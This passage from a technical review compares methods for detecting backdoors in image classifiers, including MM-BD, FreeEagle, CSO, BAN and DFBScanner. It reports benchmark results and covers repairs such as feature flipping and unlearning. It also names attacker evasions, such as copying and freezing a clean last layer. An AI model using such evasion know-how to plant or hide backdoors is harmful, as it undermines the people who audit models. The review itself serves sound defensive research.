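Every method described so far produces an altered image. To do so, the search either assumes a form for the trigger, which may be wrong, or uses a U-Net flexible enough to produce adversarial perturbations instead. A defender who mainly wants to know whether a model has a backdoor doesn't need this image. Any trigger must change the internal activations so that the target class gets the highest score, and the weights must produce that change. The methods below look for signs of this in the activations, outputs or weights, and are ordered from those that recover the most of the trigger to those that recover the least.

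### A shift that all triggered images share

The half-pixel warp adds 5 to a pixel in one image and subtracts 5 in another, so the average pixel change is zero. Inside the network, the changes can agree. In the four-neuron model from the section on FeatureRE, the trigger moves the dog's features from (5, 1, 0, 0) to (4, 1, 0, 8.9) and the cat's from (1, 6, 1, 0) to (1, 5, 1, 9.1). The average shift is

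(−0.5, −0.5, 0, 9)

Adding it to the clean dog's features gives (4.5, 0.5, 0, 9), and "ship" wins by 9 to 4.5.

*CEPA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) searches for such a shift. It lets the perturbation differ from one image to the next and looks for what the perturbations have in common at an internal layer, so it can cover warps as well as patches. It also relies on the network having overfitted to the trigger, which should produce unusually large activations. Earlier work had used an additive search at an internal layer to detect a backdoor whose trigger multiplied pixel values, though *CEPA* calls that demonstration quite limited.

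*Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025), also from Penn State, describes a detector that estimates the backdoor in the classifier's activations and identifies its target class without access to the training set. The paper reports that the detector compares favourably with a range of published defences and performs well against several ways of inserting a trigger.

### Made-up features for each class

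FreeEagle needs no images at all. Fu and colleagues split the network near the middle and invent a feature vector for each class by adjusting random numbers. With *h* as the later part of the network and *a* as the invented vector, the search for class *c* solves

minimise over a:  L( h(a), c ) + λ ‖a‖

where λ is 0.005 and keeps the activations from growing without limit. If the layer's activations can't be negative, *a* can't be either. FreeEagle does this twice per class and averages the results.

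It then passes each vector through *h* and records the probabilities of the other classes. A vector made for "dog" should give every other class a probability near zero. In a backdoored model, Fu and colleagues expect the target class to get a slightly higher probability, perhaps 0.01 where other classes get 0.00001, because training has made trigger features override dog features in the later layers.

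For each class, FreeEagle averages the probabilities it receives from the other classes' vectors. The model's score is

(largest average − third quartile) / (third quartile − first quartile)

If the quartiles are 0.001 and 0.003 and the largest average is 0.02, the score is 8.5. A very low score is also suspicious, because a backdoor can raise one class's average to the level of another that was already high, so that no single class stands out. For example, "cat" may have a high average even in a clean model because cats resemble dogs. FreeEagle therefore measures how far the score is from a typical clean value, which Fu and colleagues set at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones.

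The table shows the share of filter backdoors it found with 1% to 5% of clean models flagged.

| Filter backdoor | Traffic signs, 43 classes | ImageNet subset, 20 classes | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All source classes, FreeEagle | 100% | 99% | 85% | 79% |
| All source classes, Neural Cleanse | 51% | 23% | 13% | 32% |
| Selected source classes, FreeEagle | 84% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
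| Selected source classes, Neural Cleanse | 4% | 0% | 2% | 28% |

Having more classes helps detection because an outlier is easier to recognise. FreeEagle also detected 86% of composite backdoors, whose triggers consist of benign features, and 62% of backdoors triggered by a green meadow. The tests did not include warping or input-aware triggers.

FreeEagle is "data-free" only in the sense that it needs no images. Fu and colleagues used 30% of their clean and backdoored models to set a separate detection threshold for each combination of dataset, network and attack. A defender does not know the attack, so could not choose the matching threshold. With a single threshold for all combinations, FreeEagle detected 65% of the backdoored models and flagged 4% of the clean ones, while the best of the five other methods detected 33% of the backdoored models.

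### A class that can win by too much

Before a classifier computes probabilities, it gives each class a raw score called a logit. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, ask how far each class can get ahead of all the others on any possible input. With s_c(x) as the logit of class *c*, they solve

maximise over x:  s_c(x) − (highest logit among the other classes)

The search starts from random noise, adjusts the pixels, and keeps the best of 30 attempts. The resulting maximum margin should be abnormally large for the target class. The network overfits to the trigger because it repeats in every poisoned image, whereas a class such as "bird" covers many species and poses. Training pushes the target's logit up and the other logits down.

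A linear classifier shows part of the reason. Suppose it classifies every training image correctly by a margin of at least 5. On a clean dog, "dog" must beat "ship" by 5. Once the attacker adds a trigger *v* to the same picture, "ship" must beat "dog" by 5, so the trigger alone has to shift the balance by at least 10. With *w* for a class's weights, *t* for the target, *s* for the source class and τ for the margin,

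(w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ

This sets a minimum for the trigger's effect but doesn't limit the margins of the other classes, so a clean class with strong features of its own could still reach a larger margin. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that very uniform class features can create a natural backdoor that is hard to tell from a planted one, and that a badly unbalanced training set can cause false alarms.

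To decide whether the largest margin is abnormal, MM-BD fits a gamma distribution to the other classes' margins. If *H* is the probability that this distribution gives a smaller value than the largest margin, and *K* is the number of classes, then

p = 1 − H^(K−1)

The exponent is needed because the largest of many values is often high by chance. MM-BD reports a backdoor if *p* is below 0.05. With ten classes, an *H* of 0.999 gives a *p* of 0.009 and a detection, while an *H* of 0.99 gives a *p* of 0.086 and no detection.

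MM-BD uses no clean images and no reference models. Wang and colleagues expect it to work on sample-specific triggers too, because triggers that differ in pixels still resemble one another in some internal layer. Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 models with 10% of the training images poisoned. MM-BD detected the backdoor and identified the correct target class in 98% of runs for WaNet, 88% for input-aware triggers and 66% for BppAttack.

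### Taking the class's own features out of the search

Those rates fell when Yang and colleagues poisoned fewer images. A target class's large margin comes partly from the trigger and partly from the class's ordinary features, while any other class's margin comes only from the latter. If the trigger contributes little, a class that is naturally easy to recognise can match or exceed the target's margin. Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO) discourages the search from using the ordinary features of the class under test, so that the remaining margin comes mainly from the trigger.

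Yang and colleagues first explain the idea with a linear classifier. They assume that the weights of a clean class are a weighted sum of its training examples, and that the target's weights also include a triggered example. A detector looks for the input *y* of length 1 that gives class *c* the highest score. CSO adds a condition:

maximise over y:  w_c · y,  with y at right angles to every clean example of class c

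For example, let the three inputs stand for dog features, ship features and the trigger. The weights are (10, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0, 6, 7) for "ship", the target. Without the condition, the best scores are the lengths of these vectors, 10 and 9.2, so "dog" looks more suspicious. The condition excludes the first input for "dog", which lowers its best score to 0, and the second input for "ship", which lowers its best score to 7.

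Clean classes would not score exactly 0 in a real classifier such as a multi-class perceptron, one of the paper's examples, because training also subtracts misclassified examples of other classes from a class's weights. The condition is also too strict for pixels. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class but only 3,072 values per image, so there is unlikely to be any direction at right angles to all of them.

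The practical version therefore uses a penalty on internal features:

1. For each class, learn a mask *v* that selects its ordinary features. The formula is the first step of BTI-DBF, applied to ten clean images of that class alone.
2. Compute the features of the candidate input *z*, and their cosine similarity to the masked features of each clean image.
3. Set negative similarities to 0, average over all the clean images, zeros included, and add the result to the detector's loss with a weight λ.

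As a formula, the penalty for class *c* is

average over clean images x of class c:  max( 0, cos( g(z), v_c ⊙ g(x) ) )

In the four-neuron model, the mask for "ship" selects neuron 3. A dog picture altered to imitate a ship, whose features are (5, 1, 8, 1), has a penalty of 0.84. The same dog picture with the trigger instead, whose features are (5, 1, 0, 9), has a penalty of 0.

A mask that fills with ones seems to be less of a problem for CSO than for BTI-DBF, because CSO's penalty would then compare *z* with the complete features of clean images, which contain little of the trigger anyway. CSO does need a separate mask for each class. When Yang and colleagues learned one mask for the whole model, the detection rate for a patch with a single source class fell from 96% to 88%.

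They added CSO to Neural Cleanse, to MM-BD, to a version of MM-BD that maximises the logit instead of the margin, and to PT-RED, which looks for the smallest additive pattern that moves images from one class to another. The next table covers the weakly poisoned CIFAR-10 models on which they also tested BTI-DBF. Each backdoor figure is the share of 50 runs, five on each of ten models, in which the detector found the backdoor and identified the right target. The first column is the share of runs on clean models in which it raised no alarm.

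| Detector | Clean models passed | Patch (0.1% poisoned) | WaNet (5%) | Input-aware (5%) | Clean-label (5%) | BppAttack (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 90% | 26% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 70% | 100% | 54% | 74% | 4% | 18% |
| PT-RED | 62% | 0% | 46% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| PT-RED with CSO | 72% | 54% | 62% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| MM-BD | 86% | 82% | 90% | 76% | 30% | 0% |
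| MM-BD with CSO | 96% | 92% | 88% | 84% | 76% | 36% |

With CSO, Neural Cleanse identifies the target class of WaNet models twice as often, although it still can't represent a warp. A search can therefore benefit from avoiding the wrong features even if it can't reproduce the trigger.

BppAttack remains the hardest case for MM-BD with CSO. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, its triggered images resemble the target class more closely in the network's internal representations than those of any other attack, so CSO's penalty may suppress some of the trigger's signal along with the target class's. At 10% poisoning, the detection rate rises to 88%, compared with 66% for plain MM-BD.

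Backdoors with a single source class are even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues designed MM-BD for any number of source classes, but at these low poisoning rates it found none of the single-source WaNet or BppAttack backdoors and only 10% of the input-aware ones. CSO raised the detection rate to 20% for WaNet, 36% for BppAttack and 48% for input-aware backdoors, and from 66% to 96% for patches.

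An attacker can undo much of that gain by also putting the patch on a few images from other classes and keeping their correct labels, as the TrojAI team did. MM-BD with CSO found 70% of the backdoors when such images made up 0.1% of the training set, and 46% when they made up 0.3%.

MM-BD needs no clean images on its own, but with CSO it needs a few. Five per class worked nearly as well as ten. With only one per class, the detector flagged clean models as backdoored in 30% of runs.

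### Noise in the weights

BAN changes the model and leaves the images alone. Xu and colleagues multiply each neuron's weights *w* by 1 + δ and its constant *b* by 1 + ξ, and look for the changes that do the most damage to accuracy on clean images:

maximise over δ and ξ:  L( f(x; (1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b), y ),  with every change at most ε

For CIFAR-10, ε is 0.3, so each neuron's weights change by at most 30%. In a clean model, the resulting errors should scatter over many classes. A backdoored model contains a shortcut to the target class, and damaging the neurons on that shortcut makes the model misclassify images as that class.

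The effect of the noise varied considerably between runs, so BAN combines the noise with a feature mask, which it learns using the size penalty it adds to BTI-DBF. The detector passes clean images through the network with the noise applied, keeps only the features outside the mask, and flags the model if the predictions concentrate in one class. For an all-to-all backdoor, it checks each source class separately.

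After this procedure, the backdoored version of a small network with four fully connected layers assigned 3,607 of 5,000 validation images to the target class, while the clean version assigned 419.

BAN needs a set of clean images 1% the size of the training set (500 for CIFAR-10) and takes about a minute. In its designers' tests on three larger networks, it flagged none of the 60 clean models and 17 to 20 of every 20 backdoored ones, including those with WaNet, input-aware and BppAttack triggers. The designers chose the noise level ε separately for each dataset, from 0.3 for small images down to 0.1 for ImageNet, because too much noise makes any model fail.

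### Reading the last layer

DFBScanner, presented in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), examines only the model's last layer and doesn't run the model. The last layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the final features plus a constant. Training a model to classify triggered images as the target class often raises that class's weights or its constant, but which one rises depends on the network and the trigger. In one ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the constant rose while the average weight looked normal.

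The scanner therefore uses up to 62 indicators per class, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector and the constant. It averages a selection of these into one score per class, then compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models. If the cosine similarity falls below a threshold, it flags the model and names the highest-scoring class as the target.

The scanner detected 97.2% of 4,320 backdoored models covering ten kinds of trigger, including WaNet, input-aware, ISSBA and BppAttack. It wrongly flagged 4.2% of 382 clean models and took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. Yu and colleagues break these results down by dataset and network but not by trigger, so the scanner may perform poorly on some triggers despite the high average. For example, it missed 20 of 100 backdoored VGG16 models trained on CIFAR-10. With ten models per attack,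 it could have missed two from every attack or all the models from two attacks.

The speed depends on preparation, for which Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the indicators and thresholds. Leaving out half of the attacks lowered the detection rate on CIFAR-10 only from 90.2% to 88.2%, so the preparation does not require examples of every attack. A model-sharing platform could also look for outliers among many models of the same design. Someone with a single downloaded model can neither choose thresholds this way nor make that comparison. An attacker who controls training can also make detection harder by copying the last layer from a clean model and freezing it. This cut the detection rate on CIFAR-10 to 11.7% and lowered the attack's success rate by 9.4 percentage points.

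Yu and colleagues also retested MM-BD and FreeEagle on 1,200 backdoored models. Even with detection thresholds tuned for these tests, MM-BD detected 38.7% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 21.4% of clean ones, while FreeEagle detected 37.9% and wrongly flagged 12.4%. The models covered 12 network designs, many more than in the original papers. Evidently, a detector that assumes nothing about the trigger's form can still depend on assumptions about the network.

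### What the defender gives up

Other people can check an inverted trigger by looking at it, applying it to new images and counting how many change class. They can't check a low *p* value or an odd list of weights this way, so a false alarm is hard to recognise. This is a serious drawback for patches but matters less for warps and filters, because the inverted image rarely resembles the planted trigger and, as Mirzaei and colleagues point out, may be only an adversarial perturbation.

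Unlearning also requires images that activate the backdoor. FreeEagle produces feature vectors and MM-BD produces images generated from noise, and a defender cannot apply either to clean images as a trigger. MM-BD and BAN include repair methods that do not need a trigger, while Yu and colleagues leave repair to future work.

Knowing that a model has a backdoor does not reveal which incoming pictures carry the trigger. A defender who has found a shift in activation space might be able to identify them by checking whether a new picture's features lie unusually far along it. The other detectors identify only the target class, but Wang and colleagues note that the model's predictions of other classes may still be trustworthy. With an all-to-one backdoor, the owner could therefore keep using the model and have a person check only the pictures assigned to the target class, which would be about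 a tenth of all pictures if there are ten equally common classes. If the backdoor is all-to-all, the person would have to check every prediction.

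## How do the methods compare when tested on the same models?

FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF all did well in their designers' own tests. FeatureRE and UNICORN were both about 93% accurate at telling CIFAR-10 models with a WaNet backdoor from clean ones, and BTI-DBF found the right target class in every run on its WaNet models. Between 2024 and 2026, four teams ran one or more of these methods on the same models as other defences. The scores were often much lower, and the ranking changed from one comparison to the next. Each team was also presenting a new method, which came first overall in that team's comparison.

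### Finding the target class

Xu and colleagues, who developed BTI-DBF, trained ten CIFAR-10 models per attack and ran each method five times on each model. The table gives the target identification rate, with the feature distance in brackets. Guessing would identify the target 10% of the time.

| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% (8.20) | 82% (22.52) | 100% (18.34) | 100% (7.81) |
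| Blended | 100% (6.49) | 92% (33.10) | 96% (2.19) | 100% (1.79) |
| Clean-label | 100% (0.09) | 88% (0.24) | 100% (0.37) | 100% (0.09) |
| WaNet | 16% (0.41) | 18% (0.85) | 86% (0.50) | 100% (0.15) |
| Input-aware | 18% (0.09) | 22% (0.13) | 18% (0.09) | 100% (0.03) |
| BppAttack | 16% (11.75) | 16% (11.79) | 34% (12.38) | 98% (6.38) |

FeatureRE does no better than Neural Cleanse on the three triggers it should handle best, and does worse on the three simpler ones. Among the harder triggers, UNICORN clearly succeeds only on WaNet, and its rate there fell on other datasets, to 34% on traffic signs and 28% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Both rates are far above chance (about 2% and 1%), but Neural Cleanse reached 36% and 20%, and BTI-DBF stayed at 94% or above on both datasets.

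Small differences in the table mean little, because the 50 runs were done on only ten models and so are not independent. But the gap between 18% and 100% is too large to be due to chance.

### A small distance with the wrong class

Some methods picked the wrong target class even though they produced images whose features were close to those of truly triggered images. This mismatch was clearest on the larger datasets. On ImageNet models with input-aware triggers, UNICORN had a slightly smaller feature distance than BTI-DBF (0.27 versus 0.29), but it identified the target class in 32% of runs, while BTI-DBF did so in 100%. Xu and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

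One likely reason is that distance ignores which side of a decision boundary the features are on. In the four-neuron model from the section on FeatureRE, the planted trigger gives the dog picture the features (4, 1, 0, 8.9), so "ship" outscores "dog" by 8.9 to 4. Suppose one search produces (4, 1, 0, 3) and another (4, 1, 0, 16). The first is closer to the planted trigger's features, at a distance of 5.9 against 7.1, but the model still labels its picture "dog". With the second, the model labels the picture "ship", as it does with the planted trigger.

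A small distance can also mean that the trigger itself barely moves the features. A search that returned every image unchanged would have a distance equal to the planted trigger's own effect. For BppAttack, all five rival methods had distances between 11.75 and 12.38, although they search in quite different ways. One would expect such similar distances if they had all missed the trigger and the distance mostly measured the trigger's own effect. The distance for unaltered clean images would show whether this happened.

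Methods that search each class separately can fail in a third way. They may find a good trigger for the true target but then choose another class because its trigger is smaller or works on more images. If the reported distance comes from the true target's trigger, a method can have a small distance and still choose the wrong class.

### Detection with clean models included

The BTI-DBF comparison contains no clean models, so it can't show false alarms. Xu and colleagues, the separate team that developed BAN, included them. They trained 20 clean models and 20 models per attack on each of three networks, ResNet-18, VGG16 and DenseNet121, all on CIFAR-10. Adding up their results over the three networks gives the number of models flagged out of 60:

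| Models | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | FeatureRE | UNICORN | Repaired BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 56 | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended | 59 | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 27 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 11 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| **Average accuracy, as published** | 60.56% | 59.17% | 72.50% | 78.61% | 86.39% | 97.22% |
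| **Accuracy with clean and backdoored models weighted equally** | 76.3% | 75.5% | 76.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 98.3% |

"Repaired" BTI-DBF is the version with the BAN team's penalty on the size of the mask.

The newer searches find many more of the input-aware and BppAttack backdoors, but miss more of the patches. FeatureRE missed 14 of the 60 patch models and UNICORN missed 11, while Neural Cleanse missed four. The BAN paper attributes this to weak backdoor features in the patch models, but a simpler explanation is that a patch fits the mask-and-pattern formula exactly. Neural Cleanse adjusts only a mask and a pattern, whereas a method with one or two U-Nets can settle on far more wrong solutions.

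UNICORN flagged 6 of the 20 clean models as backdoored on ResNet-18, 6 on VGG16 and 8 on DenseNet121. In the original UNICORN paper's tests, it flagged one in 20 clean models.

This mostly doesn't show in the published averages, which give equal weight to each of the 18 combinations of network and attack. Only three of those combinations are clean, so 300 of the 360 models have a backdoor. A program that flagged every model would score 83.3%, higher than UNICORN, FeatureRE, TABOR and Neural Cleanse. If the clean models as a group count as much as the backdoored ones, that program scores 50% and UNICORN drops from third place to last. Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE end up half a percentage point apart.

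False alarms matter even more if backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, with the same mix of attacks as in the BAN tests. At the rates in the table, UNICORN would flag about 8 of those 10 and about 330 of the 990 clean models, so only one alarm in 42 would be real. Neural Cleanse would find about 5 of the 10. It raised no false alarms on 60 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%, which would mean about 50 clean models flagged in this example.

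### Why the figures disagree

BAN counts a WaNet model as detected if a method flags it for any reason, while BTI-DBF measures whether the method identifies the right target class. FeatureRE flagged 15 of the 20 WaNet models with a ResNet-18 network in the BAN tests but identified the target class in 18% of runs in the BTI-DBF tests. Both results could hold for the same models if FeatureRE often flagged them but identified the wrong class.

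Target identification can also be the easier test, because it depends only on which class the model predicts most often for the altered images. For example, an inverted trigger might be applied to 1,000 images spread evenly over ten classes and send just 5% of the other classes' images to the target class, "ship". The model then predicts "ship" 145 times and each other class 95 times, so the method identifies the target correctly even though its trigger almost never works. A detector that looks for a strong concentration in one class would correctly find very little. This may partly explain why BTI-DBF identified the target of every blended model in its designers' tests, while the original version flagged none of the 20 blended models in the BAN team's tests.

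Attacks with the same name also differ between papers. The BTI-DBF team used a 2 by 2 pixel patch and a blend ratio of 0.1 for the blended trigger, while the BAN team used a 3 by 3 pixel patch and a ratio of 0.2. The BAN team also trained for 200 epochs instead of 300 and started from a learning rate a tenth as large. Yang and colleagues had already shown, with weakly poisoned models, how much a backdoor's training can change a detector's results.

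The number of clean images is a less convincing explanation. The FeatureRE paper tested its method with 100 images, the BAN paper tested it with 500 and the BTI-DBF paper with 2,500. FeatureRE did worse with 500 and 2,500 images than with 100, although more data should help it.

Tuning probably matters more. BTI-DBF ran FeatureRE and UNICORN on their default settings. When BAN did the same, FeatureRE could not find even patch triggers until its limits were loosened, and UNICORN found triggers even in clean models. If the defaults failed in the same way on BTI-DBF's models, the low scores in that paper partly reflect unsuitable settings. Those scores are still informative about practical use, because a defender with one suspicious model would face the same difficulty.

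A team also knows its own method best and has usually developed it on similar models, which can favor that method even when the team tries to be fair. The BAN paper reports tuning FeatureRE and UNICORN as well as its own method, but running Neural Cleanse and TABOR on default settings.

### Two teams, one measure, the same dataset

The BTI-DBF team and Mirzaei and colleagues, who developed DISTIL, both measured target identification on traffic-sign models, so disagreement between their results can't come from differences in what they measured or in the classification task. Each cell gives the BTI-DBF team's figure first and the DISTIL team's second.

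| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% / 65% | 100% / 75% | 94% / 80% |
| Blended | 98% / 65% | 92% / 65% | 96% / 70% |
| WaNet | 36% / 25% | 34% / 45% | 100% / 65% |
| Input-aware | 22% / 30% | 32% / 45% | 100% / 65% |
| BppAttack | 18% / 45% | 18% / 40% | 100% / 50% |

Every method did worse on patches and blended triggers in the DISTIL tests, so those models were probably harder in general. The tests covered several network designs, including a vision transformer, and the older methods had only 1% of the clean data instead of 5%. But general difficulty can't explain the last three rows, where UNICORN improved while BTI-DBF lost between 35 and 50 percentage points. BTI-DBF still came first among these three methods in every row, though its lead over UNICORN on BppAttack shrank from 82 points to 10.

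The DISTIL paper also shows how strongly a ranking depends on the triggers in the test. These are averages of its detection accuracies over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and over six rounds of TrojAI image models:

| Test models | Neural Cleanse | K-arm | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, eleven attacks | 62.0% | 63.7% | 71.0% | 82.2% | 90.4% |
| TrojAI, six rounds | 63.9% | 80.1% | 60.0% | 67.6% | 81.5% |

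K-arm, which searches for a small patch, ranks near the bottom in the first row and near the top in the second. UNICORN scores nine points higher than Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 but lower in all six TrojAI rounds. Those rounds mostly involve patches, so UNICORN's flexibility helps little. Many of the triggers also work on only one source class, which makes them harder to find.

These accuracies should be read with some caution. The team tested 100 clean models but combined false alarms and missed backdoors into one figure. UNICORN's accuracy on traffic signs is also within half a percentage point of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 for all eleven attacks. That is surprisingly close, since the models were trained separately and the traffic-sign models have 43 classes while the CIFAR-10 models have ten. The results on the two datasets should probably not count as independent confirmation of each other.

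### The newest comparison

The most recent large comparison, by Yu and colleagues in 2026, covers 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models across 12 network designs. It includes FeatureRE and Neural Cleanse but not UNICORN or BTI-DBF.

| Method | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 58.3% | 13.8% |
| FeatureRE | 43.7% | 12.9% |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% |
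| DFBScanner | 97.2% | 1.0% |

Yu and colleagues give a total of 45.33% for Neural Cleanse, but their results for the four datasets add up to 700 of the 1,200 models, or 58.3%, so we use that figure instead. With the corrected total, Neural Cleanse finds clearly more backdoors than FeatureRE, at almost the same rate of false alarms.

FeatureRE did worst on CIFAR-10, the dataset its designers had tested it on most. It flagged 27% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, compared with 80% to 100% for each attack in its designers' tests. Yu and colleagues used six network architectures for CIFAR-10, while the designers' main results came from ResNet-18 alone. FeatureRE also missed 5 of the 20 patch backdoors in handwritten-digit models, while Neural Cleanse found them all.

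BARBIE, a 2025 detector that examines a network's later layers without using any images, found twice as many backdoors as FeatureRE but also flagged more than half of the clean models. If clean and backdoored models count equally, its accuracy is 64%, slightly below FeatureRE's 65%, so the detection rate is again misleading without the false alarm rate. Yu and colleagues suggest that their clean models, trained from different random starting points, were too varied for BARBIE's decision rule.

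The thresholds in this comparison were more favourable than a defender could expect. Yu and colleagues found that the fixed thresholds of Neural Cleanse and MM-BD no longer worked well when the network or dataset changed, so they chose new ones for each combination of network and dataset, using models they already knew to be clean or backdoored.

Running time also limits these comparisons. A full FeatureRE search took about 14 hours per model on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. To save time on Tiny ImageNet and traffic signs, Yu and colleagues ran FeatureRE and Neural Cleanse only on the suspected target class, and they report that this hardly affected accuracy. The BAN paper compares BAN only with BTI-DBF on its two 200-class datasets. There is therefore little evidence on how the slower methods perform on models with many classes.

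### Results from the TrojAI programme

TrojAI offers a different kind of evidence because separate groups built the detectors and the test models. The detector teams submitted their programs to run on models they had never seen, and the group that built those models scored the results. Reese and colleagues report inversion results for 17 rounds, five of them on image classifiers. The scores are areas under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

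| Image round | Purdue | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

A detector with a good AUC can still give misleading probabilities. TrojAI also scored cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a detector that always answered "50%" would score 0.69. Purdue's scores were between 0.30 and 0.34. Indiana's were 6.19, 1.54 and 1.35, so although its detector ranked models better than chance, its stated probabilities could not be taken literally.

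TrojAI's image triggers included colour filters such as a sepia tone, which the organisers called "instagram-triggers". The August 2020 round was one of those that used them, and Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on its filter models. The AUC for that round combines patches and filters, but it can still be used to estimate a minimum AUC for filters. If half of the backdoored test models had filters, a detector that found every patch and guessed on every filter would score 0.75. Purdue's score of 0.91 would then require an AUC of at least 0.82 on the filters alone.

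This is a good result for filters, though the task was easier than the one a defender usually faces. The teams knew from the example models that triggers could be polygons or filters, so they could write a search for each, as Liu and colleagues did in their version of ABS. Teams also had about 1,000 labelled models to learn from in each of three early rounds and 288 in the September 2022 round, whereas someone with a single downloaded model has no such collection. SRI's published method uses labelled models to train a second classifier, which predicts whether a model has a backdoor based on the shape, colour and effect of the inverted triggers. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models.

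The organisers also tried to make the clean models accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, so that ordinary errors and natural weaknesses would look less like backdoors. False positives were still a major problem, and they may well be more common with models from the internet, which have had no such preparation.

TrojAI provides little evidence about FeatureRE and UNICORN specifically, although both came out of the Purdue team's work with the University of Massachusetts. Reese and colleagues list competition scores by team, and for these two methods they repeat the figures from the original papers. The scores also don't cover warps or triggers that a network generates for each image.

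Reese and colleagues say that inversion assumes a trigger that is consistent and small in feature space, can fail when a trigger is designed to be indistinguishable from patterns in benign data, and often needs too much computation for large-scale or real-time use. They recommend combining it with other kinds of detection. In the image rounds, that could mean adding weight analysis, which is much faster and works best on smaller models when the defender has other models to compare them with.

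## Does recovering a trigger make it possible to remove the backdoor?

A defender who finds a backdoor can discard the model, but may lack the data or computing power to train a replacement. The defender can instead try to repair the model, and an inverted trigger can help in three ways. FeatureRE reverses the activations of the neurons its search identified. BTI-DBF either retrains the model to ignore the trigger or trains a second network to remove the trigger from incoming pictures. Researchers usually judge the repair by how often the planted trigger still works afterwards.

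### Flipping, unlearning and cleaning

FeatureRE's search returns a mask over the features of the last convolutional layer. To repair the model, Wang and colleagues change the sign of every feature that the mask selects:

flip(a)ᵢ = −aᵢ if the mask selects feature i, and aᵢ otherwise

The repaired model is h(flip(g(x))), where *g* is the feature extractor and *h* is the classification head. In the four-neuron model, the triggered dog has the features (4, 1, 0, 8.9). Flipping neuron 4 changes the score for "ship" from 8.9 to −8.9, so "dog" has the highest score, 4. The scores for clean pictures hardly change, because neuron 4 is inactive on them. If the mask selected neuron 3 instead, the trigger would keep working and the model would stop recognising real ships.

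Flipping needs no training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which used ten clean images per class, it cut the planted trigger's average success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.6 percentage points. The tests covered filter, WaNet and input-aware triggers, but not patches or BppAttack.

BTI-DBF's unlearning changes the weights. Its trigger generator *G* turns each clean image *x* into a triggered one, and Xu and colleagues fine-tune the model on both versions with the correct label *y*:

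minimise over the weights:  L( f(x), y ) + L( f(G(x)), y ) + ‖ g(x) − g(G(x)) ‖

The first term preserves accuracy on clean images, and the second teaches the model to label triggered images correctly. The third makes the features of the clean and triggered versions more similar. The method runs for five rounds, inverting the trigger again on the updated model after each round of fine-tuning. After one round, the planted trigger still worked on 42.31% of images for BppAttack and 31.79% for a blended trigger, compared with 5.02% and 7.92% after five.

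The third use leaves the model alone. A cleaning network *C* learns to undo what *G* does, without damaging pictures that carry no trigger. For both z = G(x) and z = x, training minimises

L( f(C(z)), y ) + ‖ g(x) − g(C(z)) ‖ + ‖ x − C(z) ‖

Every incoming picture then passes through *C* before it reaches the model. In Xu and colleagues' tests on three datasets, the planted trigger then worked on at most 9.40% of images, and benign accuracy fell by less than six points. The cleaning network can also help detect triggered pictures, since their label usually changes after cleaning. On CIFAR-10, this check detected 88.5% to 99.0% of them, depending on the attack.

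### The same repairs in other hands

Two teams tested flipping and unlearning on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the planted trigger's success rate after each repair. Before repair, it was above 97% in every case. The last column is a control in which Xu and colleagues, the BAN team, only fine-tuned the model on clean images.

| Planted trigger | Flipping, BTI-DBF tests | Flipping, BAN tests | Unlearning, BTI-DBF tests | Unlearning, BAN tests | Fine-tuning only, BAN tests |
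|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 35.42% | 99.79% | 1.36% | 13.12% | 87.81% |
| Blended | 40.50% | 39.28% | 7.92% | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| WaNet | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.94% | 4.89% | 1.10% |
| Input-aware | 0.39% | 0.00% | 1.22% | 1.59% | 0.46% |
| BppAttack | 100.00% | 98.13% | 5.02% | 2.73% | 4.46% |

Flipping remains effective against WaNet and input-aware triggers, two of the three kinds in its original tests. It has almost no effect on BppAttack, and against patches it ranges from partly effective to useless. In BTI-DBF's tests on traffic signs, patches and blended triggers still worked on every image after flipping.

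The good repair results are odd, though, because FeatureRE usually picked the wrong target class for both triggers in the BTI-DBF inversion tests. If the repair tests used similar searches, features found for the wrong class were often good enough to disable the backdoor, which would make these backdoors unusually easy to disable.

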